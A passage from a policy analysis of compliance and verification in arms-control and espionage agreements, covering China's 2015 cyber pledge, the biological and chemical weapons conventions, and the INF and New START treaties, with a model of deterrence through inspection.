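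The monthly figures are for "active" compromises, so an intrusion that lasted six months presumably counts in all six. That would explain how one month could have more than 70 when the total was only 262. It also means that the monthly figures could fall either because hackers broke in less often or because they stayed for less time.

The number for May 2016 might also be too low, because FireEye published the report in June and couldn't count break-ins that nobody had discovered yet. But this can't explain a decline that started two years earlier. FireEye made its money from companies that were afraid of hackers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the decline.

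The decline in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, before the pledge. FireEye noticed another drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid bad publicity during the summit. FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave more credit to Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

The hacking continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had begun collecting files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal them. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye saw no theft there.

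These cases don't prove that China broke the pledge. Navigation software is useful to both an army and a business, and FireEye said it couldn't confidently classify such a theft without knowing who used the files afterwards. It also couldn't tell how many of the 72 groups took orders from the government, since some might be contractors, patriotic volunteers or criminals. Even so, security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

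### The American accusations of 2018

The American government took a different view under President Donald Trump. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, who handles trade disputes for the president, published a report on China's technology policies. The report, as quoted by Asia Times, found that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks for over a decade. In a memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), Trump repeated the accusation in the present tense and told the Trade Representative to act on tariffs.

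Much of that decade came before the pledge, so the length of the record doesn't show a breach. The Trade Representative claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement, but the State Department was more cautious, saying in July only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs, which may partly explain why it was more definite.

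The criminal charges that followed are also mixed evidence. In October 2018, prosecutors charged ten people, including two officers of China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, over a scheme to steal jet engine technology. But the alleged hacking ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. Charges filed in December 2018 were more relevant because they covered hacking that allegedly continued into 2018. Prosecutors accused two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, of working with the same ministry to break into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and use that access to reach those firms' clients.

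China denied all this, and its foreign ministry accused the United States of making up the December allegations. On the trade complaints, China "largely denied there were problems" with its policies on technology transfer and intellectual property, according to the American report quoted in Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds*. No court heard the December case against Zhu and Zhang, who were in China, and no neutral body had the job of deciding whether anyone had broken the pledge. Some commercial theft probably continued or resumed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much, or whether it ever returned to its early 2014 level.

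### Why the hacking declined

There are three main explanations for the decline, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | When intrusions should fall | Where they should fall | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| American threats | After the charges or the threat of sanctions | Mostly in the United States | Hacking returns if the threat fades |
| China's military reorganization | As the reforms take effect | Everywhere, especially among army hackers | Hacking returns under new management |
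| Better hiding | When hackers change their methods | Wherever investigators rely on old clues | Investigators find break-ins from the quiet years |

The timing suggests that sanctions didn't start the decline in intrusions. Obama didn't sign the order allowing them until April 2015, when intrusions had been falling for months. The criminal charges fit the timing much better, since prosecutors announced them in May 2014, just before the decline began. But Xi was reorganizing China's hacking forces at about the same time. He took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, and he was cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, which could include army hackers selling secrets to companies on the side.

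The biggest military reform, which put China's military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force on December 31, 2015, came too late to start the decline. It could help explain the very low numbers in early 2016, and a FireEye manager told FCW that the upheaval might have caused an "administrative lull."

Comparing targets could separate the two explanations, because American charges should have protected American companies more than others. FireEye reported a decline across the United States and the other 25 countries together, but it didn't publish separate monthly figures. The evidence from individual groups is mixed. One group stopped attacking American organizations after 2014 but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky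 saw new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). Hackers might have moved to those countries to avoid American punishment, or because Xi wanted more intelligence on China's neighbors.

The decline is probably due in part to hackers hiding their work better. A State Department security report quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'* raised the possibility that FireEye was detecting less of the Chinese hacking that took place. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. The final victims would also have had trouble noticing attacks that came through computer service firms, the route described in the December 2018 charges. But FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups it followed.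 *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials, who have their own sources, largely agreed that the drop was part of Xi's changes.

The decline was therefore probably real, though smaller than the count suggests. The timing of Xi's reforms and the American charges means either could help explain why it began, but they came too close together to tell which mattered more. The accusations of 2018 slightly favor the reforms as the explanation, because the hackers charged in 2014 were army officers, while those charged in 2018 allegedly worked for or with the civilian spy agency. But that agency's officers had allegedly been stealing engine designs since 2010, so the hacking didn't simply pass from the army to the agency.

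The threat of sanctions better explains the promise itself. China agreed to it within weeks of the reports about sanctions, and got little else in return. The threat may also have helped keep the numbers low afterwards, although nobody can observe what China would have done without it.

### A promise with a penalty behind it

Besides these numbers, the payoffs in Gan's table also support combining a voluntary promise with a threat. In the table, cheating stops being worthwhile at a 32 percent chance of getting caught. If getting caught brings sanctions that lower the cheat's payoff by 1.0, as well as a return to the race, cheating is worth 3.2 − 3.2*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of getting caught. Complying is still worth 2.5, so a chance of about 22 percent is enough to make cheating no longer worthwhile. Whether the promise is legally binding doesn't affect this calculation.

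The promise still adds to the threat of sanctions because it makes clear to both sides which conduct will be penalized, and it lets a government stop without admitting past wrongdoing. Xi could say that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets, and Obama could hold back the sanctions without appearing to give in.

Obama's threat was also believable, because sanctions on five companies would have done the United States fairly little harm and he already had the legal authority to impose them. The sanctions could also have come late and still hurt, because a stolen pipe design doesn't decide a contest between two great powers the way a breakout in AI might.

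A threat also works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving well. In September 2018 the United States put tariffs on about $200 billion of Chinese imports, citing many complaints, including pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. China could hardly have escaped those tariffs just by stopping its hackers, so it had less reason to hold them back.

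## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Two binding treaties each ban a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for nearly all its time as a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which has confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

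| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons |
| How a breach would be seen | No inspections | Declarations, routine inspections, inspections on demand |
| What would answer it | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Loss of membership rights, joint penalties, referral to the UN |
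| What leaving costs | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice and restrictions on trade |
| Why a rival would join | Others give up the weapons too | The same, plus access to trade in chemicals |

The two treaties have the same legal force and nearly the same notice period for withdrawal, so comparing them helps show what inspection adds. The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for.

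### A ban without inspectors

The biological treaty bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with the equipment to deliver them. Legality depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Soviet governments had long resisted inspections on their territory, and American officials doubted that inspections could work for biological weapons. Because the United States had already given up the weapons, even an unverified treaty would require little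 more of it and might restrain other countries.

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may then investigate. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into itself. The United States suspected the Soviet Union for years and never filed a complaint.

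In October 2022, Russia filed the first complaint to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, over alleged military biological work in Ukraine. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations* that the Council's members found the evidence unconvincing. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, so the proposal failed for lack of votes rather than by veto. A month earlier, the treaty's members had discussed the charges at a special meeting. Most participants rejected them, but the meeting needed consensus and so reached no conclusion, according to The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*. The procedure can't convict a great power or formally clear a country that a great power accuses.

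### The secret Soviet program

At about the time Nixon ended the American program, the Soviet government decided to build a large one of its own using the new tools of genetic engineering (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It signed the treaty in 1972 but continued the program, which included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company.

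The Soviet Union may have pursued biological weapons because it believed the United States was doing the same. In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Inspections of American laboratories could have corrected that mistake. But Soviet leaders had resisted inspections themselves, so fear of American cheating is unlikely to fully explain the Soviet program.

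In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1980, American intelligence analysts suspected a weapons accident, but some allies and independent experts thought their evidence was thin (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Governments argued about the outbreak for twelve years because outside investigators couldn't examine the site.

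Defectors revealed the full size of the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2019), a security research center at the University of Maryland. After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away convinced that they had seen a weapons program, though their hosts denied it.

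In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September his government acknowledged violating the treaty until March of that year, and agreed to let American inspectors into its laboratories in return for similar access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992). The arrangement broke down within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' account leaves open whether Russia still has parts of the program.

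The United States gave up its biological weapons after Nixon's announcement, which wasn't legally binding when he made it, but the Soviet Union expanded its program despite being bound by a treaty. Each government's aims probably mattered more than the law. American commanders saw little use for weapons that act slowly and can drift back over the army that releases them, while Soviet planners thought genetic engineering could make such weapons much better. The treaty gave the Soviets no good reason to expect to be caught, and they hid the program for most of two decades.

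### The failed inspection protocol

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, and by 2001 they had a 218-page draft. Each country would have to declare the sites that mattered most, such as large vaccine plants and laboratories working on defenses against germ warfare. A small international staff would visit some of these sites at random and ask about gaps in the declarations. It could also investigate a suspicious site or outbreak at a member's request.

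On July 25, 2001, American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol and said no changes could fix it. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because the United States also opposed further work on such an agreement.

The US State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues that inspections would fail for biological weapons even though they worked for chemical ones. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of recognizable plants make them, and any plant its government hasn't declared is automatically suspicious. But almost any sizable biology laboratory could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit a random sample of a nearly arbitrary list, mostly in countries that nobody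 suspected. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections wouldn't give a complete picture.

He also thought the visits could do harm. Inspectors might work out a drug company's production methods or learn about American defenses against germ attacks. If a company restricted what inspectors saw, a competitor or hostile government could treat that as a sign of guilt. A few weeks later, newspapers revealed that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive and legal. The project shows why they worried about disclosure and why other countries might have wanted inspections.

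Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, replied that Mahley was comparing the draft with a perfect system rather than with the existing treaty, which had no required declarations and no visits. The draft covered only the most relevant sites, and national surveys suggested there were 30 to 50 of these in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 across the five Nordic countries. The United States would receive at most seven visits a year, far fewer than its companies already received from domestic regulators. The chemical treaty already exposed the same companies to inspection, with weaker protection for trade secrets. American negotiators had also pushed to shorten the list of sites, so it was odd for the United States to reject the list as incomplete.

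If a country declares 50 sites and gets seven random visits in a year, a weapons program hidden at one site has a 14 percent chance of a visit, well below the 32 percent that deterred cheating in Gan's table. If ten of the 50 sites are involved, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is about 81 percent. The protocol might have made a program on the Soviet scale much harder to hide, provided that inspectors recognized what they saw. It would have done less against a small program, especially at an undeclared site.

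James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in negotiating the original treaty, acknowledged the protocol's flaws but told Congress that American security would be "enhanced" by completing it, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), which also contains Mahley's testimony.

The talks might have failed even without the American refusal. About fifty countries had supported finishing the negotiations, but the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported suspicions that some had endorsed the draft for political advantage because they expected the United States to block it. Mahley complained that some governments wanted members to abolish their separate export controls once the protocol took effect. Because the United States refused first, the other governments never had to show whether they would accept the final terms.

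### The biological treaty in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members by 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still described it as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings." But biological weapons haven't spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with much of this. The treaty probably helps by making these weapons shameful, though their limited military usefulness must help too.

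In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026 the group had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation between members. It would also start a new round of talks on verification, so adopting it would not bring in inspectors right away.

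The group works by consensus and has scheduled its last session for December 7 to 11, 2026. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. If the members can't agree on the whole report, the parts they have already accepted won't bind them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding."

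In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN that his government would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty. The Kremlin quickly welcomed the idea, Responsible Statecraft reported, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found no published plan behind it. At a side event in Geneva that December, American officials suggested using AI to improve countries' reports and to screen orders for DNA, but they didn't explain how it would verify compliance. The annual meeting of the treaty's members that month lasted one day instead of the planned three because Russia blocked its agenda. AI might help analysts spot odd purchases or research, but they would still need access to a suspicious laboratory to find out what work goes on there.

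### How the chemical treaty works

In June 1992, a day after the Los Angeles Times reported his admission about Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush called for a global treaty on chemical weapons. They wanted negotiators to finish it by the end of August (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement on Chemical Weapons*, 1992). Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It now has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

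Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons it has and the factories that made them. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists according to their danger and their peaceful uses. Nerve agents such as sarin are on the strictest list, while the least strict list covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Inspectors check the declarations, monitor the destruction of weapons and make routine visits to civilian plants.

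Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade chemicals on its two strictest lists with countries outside the treaty. This restriction gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

The inspectors' clearest achievement is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Russia declared about 40,000 metric tons of chemical agents and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 and finished in July 2023. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, but inspectors could see that the work was continuing, so the delays didn't look like an attempt to keep the weapons. Including the stocks of six other countries, the total destroyed was about 72,000 metric tons.

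Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed the weapons it declared, but they can't prove that it has no others. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The small amount needed for such an attack is very hard for any inspectorate to find.

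### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened to bomb it. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. The Security Council also ordered it to cooperate.

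Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war. Air strikes on the depots would probably have destroyed far less and might have released some of the chemicals.

But reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, six months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in Syria. Chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's lists because cities need it to clean their water. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but inspectors couldn't simply take it away.

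Syria had also lied about its stocks. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria hadn't declared, and it amended its declaration many times. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, partly because the sarin's chemical makeup matched ingredients from Syria's own stockpile. Inspection hadn't prevented the attack, but it had helped investigators identify the attacker.

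Russia, Syria's ally, responded by vetoing the joint team's renewal in the Security Council. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. In June 2018 the chemical treaty's members got around the veto by voting, 82 to 24, to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. The OPCW's new team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018.

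The treaty's members penalized Syria in April 2021, voting 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office in the organization. That was seven years after the chlorine attacks began, and a government fighting for survival had little reason to care. The United States had bombed a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and it attacked chemical weapons sites with Britain and France after Douma. The first strikes didn't stop the attacks. Investigators haven't blamed the government for any after Douma, but by then it was also winning the war.

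The threat of force in 2013 made Syria give up most of its large chemical arsenal, and inspectors could check that the weapons left the country. It was much harder to stop the government from using the little it had kept, or a common industrial chemical, while a permanent member of the Security Council was protecting Syria. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW said that more than 100 sites beyond those Assad had declared might have been part of his chemical weapons program.

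### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

The chemical treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. One reason is that inspectors might find nothing, which would let a guilty government claim that they had cleared it. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, but five days may be enough to clean up a small laboratory. The country can also cover sensitive equipment, as long as it tries to answer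 the inspectors' concerns in other ways.

A country that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has to name a place, which may reveal what its spies know, and the accused country can demand an inspection in return. American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty doesn't allow this. Other countries could easily copy that exception.

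No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in Syria, partly because people already knew about the attacks there. They mainly wanted to know who had carried them out, which a search of a single laboratory might not show. Parts of the country were also too dangerous, and gunmen attacked inspectors in 2014. Other members preferred to send fact-finding missions with the Syrian government's consent. Britain likewise asked the OPCW to identify the poison used on Sergei Skripal and didn't demand a search of a Russian laboratory.

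The possibility of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but it's hard to know, because outsiders can't tell successful deterrence from undetected cheating. The threat probably weakens with each year that no one uses it, since the first request becomes a more serious accusation. The OPCW runs practice inspections to keep its staff ready. Members could also request a few real ones each year, starting with their own allies, so that a request no longer looked like an accusation.

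## Inspected limits on nuclear missiles

No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. But between 1988 and 2020, American and Russian officers carried out hundreds of routine inspections at each other's missile bases, although each country had thousands of nuclear warheads meant for the other. The treaties that best show how they did it are the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, and New START, signed in 2010, which capped the long-range weapons that remained. Neither treaty set a penalty for breaking it, and both have now ended.

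### Banning a class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal, as did intercontinental missiles. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a breach. If each side could keep 100, an inspector who saw one would have to work out how many that side had in total.

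The American proposal to go to zero began partly as a political maneuver. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded President Ronald Reagan to make it in 1981, when appearing to pursue arms control helped win money from Congress for new weapons. Six years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, surprised Washington by accepting. By then the United States had missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory in about ten minutes, so their removal was valuable to him.

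Inspection was harder to agree on. The banned missiles were small and rode on trucks, so satellites could easily lose track of them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realized it couldn't accept them itself. Soviet inspectors could have looked around American factories that worked on stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. In 1986, American negotiators began working on a narrower plan, which included permanent monitoring at only one missile factory in each country.

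Each government first gave the other a list of its banned missiles and launchers and the places where it kept them. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited those places to compare the lists with what was there. They then watched crews destroy the missiles by burning, crushing, blowing up or launching them, and came back to confirm that each base had closed down. Each side could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end.

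Inspectors had no general right to search places that weren't on the lists, so a country could in principle have hidden some missiles. But a hidden force is hard to keep useful, because crews have to train and engineers have to test old missiles, and satellites might detect both.

The other weak point was the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked much like it. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray of part of the missile, taken through its container, showed the type without revealing how the legal missile worked. Soviet inspectors likewise watched the gate of a factory in Utah.

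By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American. The treaty didn't require them to destroy the nuclear warheads, whose material they could reuse.

### Checking a warhead count

New START limited nuclear missiles rather than banning them, so inspectors had to check numbers. U.S. President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), and both countries met its limits by the February 5, 2018, deadline.

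| What the treaty limited | Maximum for each side | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | Each missile or bomber |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | Every warhead actually on a missile, but one for each bomber |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | Each launcher or bomber |

Each bomber counted as one warhead, although some American bombers can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither country normally kept its bombers loaded, so inspectors would have had nothing to count on board, and the negotiators settled for a simple and somewhat arbitrary number.

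Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. The two sides exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as a missile moving to another base. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 of these notices. They also shared some data from test flights, as Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)* explains.

Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its missiles from them. The two sides could count silos and submarines by satellite, but inspectors had to check on site how many warheads a missile carried. Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that had only undeployed ones.

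Suppose an American team wants to check a Russian base with 30 missiles. The team gives a little over a day's notice that it is coming to Russia, but names the base only after it lands. The base then has to stop moving its missiles. When the inspectors arrive, the Russians give them a list of how many warheads each missile carries. The inspectors choose one missile, listed as carrying two. Russian technicians open its front, with each object inside covered to protect the design, and the inspectors count the objects. If they find three and the Russians say the third isn't nuclear, the inspectors can hold a radiation detector to it.

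Staff at the base have to fill in the whole list before they know which missile the inspectors will choose, so even one false entry is a risk. The risk grows with the amount of cheating. A country with 400 missiles that hid two extra warheads on each of 20 would gain 40 warheads, less than 3 percent of the limit. Ten inspections a year, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If the country cheated on 80 missiles, it would gain 160 warheads, but the chance of getting caught would rise to about 89 percent. Inspectors could easily miss a small breach, but they would probably catch one large enough to matter against an arsenal of 1,550 warheads.

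### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had tested the missile that way over a long distance, then fired it a shorter distance from a truck, and used the results of both tests to develop a banned weapon. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometers. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, including by placing missile defense launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

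The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after 13 years, so neither government could demand a visit to settle the matter. The treaty's joint commission could hear complaints but couldn't rule against anyone. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that the United States held talks with Russia for at least a year before making the charge public, and then took two more years to call a meeting of the commission. The United States also restricted exports to two Russian companies in 2017, without visible effect.

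The United States announced in February 2019 that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on August 2, after six months' notice. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

Under these treaties, a country that caught the other cheating had essentially no remedy except to stop complying or leave. Whether leaving hurts the cheater depends on what the other country does next. After the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia could build openly what it had allegedly been building in secret, and the United States was slow to deploy missiles of its own. The United States had another reason to leave, which was that China had never joined the treaty and had a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines,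 which is much closer to China than to Moscow.

After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of this class unless the United States did so first. NATO governments didn't take the promise seriously because they believed Russia had already deployed some. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by the promise.

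The United States could let the dispute run for five years because its existing arsenal kept it safe, as it had after the Soviet tests of 1961.

### From suspension to expiry

The New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while the West was supporting Ukraine against it. The United States responded by withholding its own notices and test data.

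Yet both governments said they would stay within the main limits until the treaty expired, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* recalls. From then on, they had a binding treaty without on-site inspections and two voluntary promises to respect its limits. American officials judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors might have missed a breach that small anyway. The limits otherwise seem to have held, perhaps because neither side urgently needed more warheads and both could still monitor the other by satellite.

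In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me." But the United States still hadn't replied when the treaty ended on February 5, 2026, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. For the first time in more than fifty years, no treaty capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

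Negotiators discussed an informal six-month extension in Abu Dhabi that week, according to an Axios report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal. The two militaries did agree to restore a high-level channel that they had suspended in 2021. Later in February, Fakti's *Reuters* (2026) reported that Russia would keep to the old limits if the United States did too. Either country could exceed the limits without building new missiles, by loading stored warheads onto existing ones.

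Washington wants a treaty that includes China. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate," RFE/RL reported. China refuses to negotiate reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen in November to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention a new treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

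Adding a third country creates a problem that goodwill alone can't solve. Perkovich writes that the United States feels it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. If it insists on as many warheads as the two of them combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, China can have none. At least one of the three would have to accept fewer weapons than it thinks it needs, or they would have to limit something other than total warheads.

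### Why inspections are hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman think the difficulty of inspection explains why most arms races never end in an agreement. A country can always prove it is complying by letting its rival look everywhere, but the rival would then also know where to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their basic model, one country may build weapons in secret and the other watches it, though similar results hold when both can do both. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. The cheat loses the rewards of the agreement if the program succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if monitoring catches it earlier. Let *S* be the largest reward the other country could offer for compliance, *k* the cost of the program, and *G* how much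 better off the cheat would be with the weapons than with the punishment. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the country can be trusted to comply only if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The faster cheating is likely to succeed, the more reliably monitoring must catch it. In an example with invented numbers, the reward is 10, the gain from the new weapons is 30 and the program costs 1. If the program has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must catch it at least 37.5 percent of the time. If the chance is 30 percent, monitoring must catch it about 71 percent of the time.

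The trade-off also limits how open inspections can be. If they reveal too much, the inspecting country may do better by attacking, or by building weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found. Suppose that happens once inspectors can detect more than 60 percent of secret programs. An agreement is then possible in the slower case, which requires a detection rate of 37.5 percent, but not in the faster one, which requires 71 percent. Without this limit, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

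How much inspection a country will accept depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. The material comes from a few large, slow factories, but assembly could be done quickly at almost any military base, so inspectors would need access to all the bases. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets to lose than a dictatorship whose army runs everything. Data centers are large and often private, which should make inspection more acceptable, but they also hold their owners' most valuable secrets.

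Perkovich is more pessimistic about software. He thinks governments can't verifiably limit cyber weapons and can at most agree not to attack certain targets with them.

### Iraq, battleships and satellites

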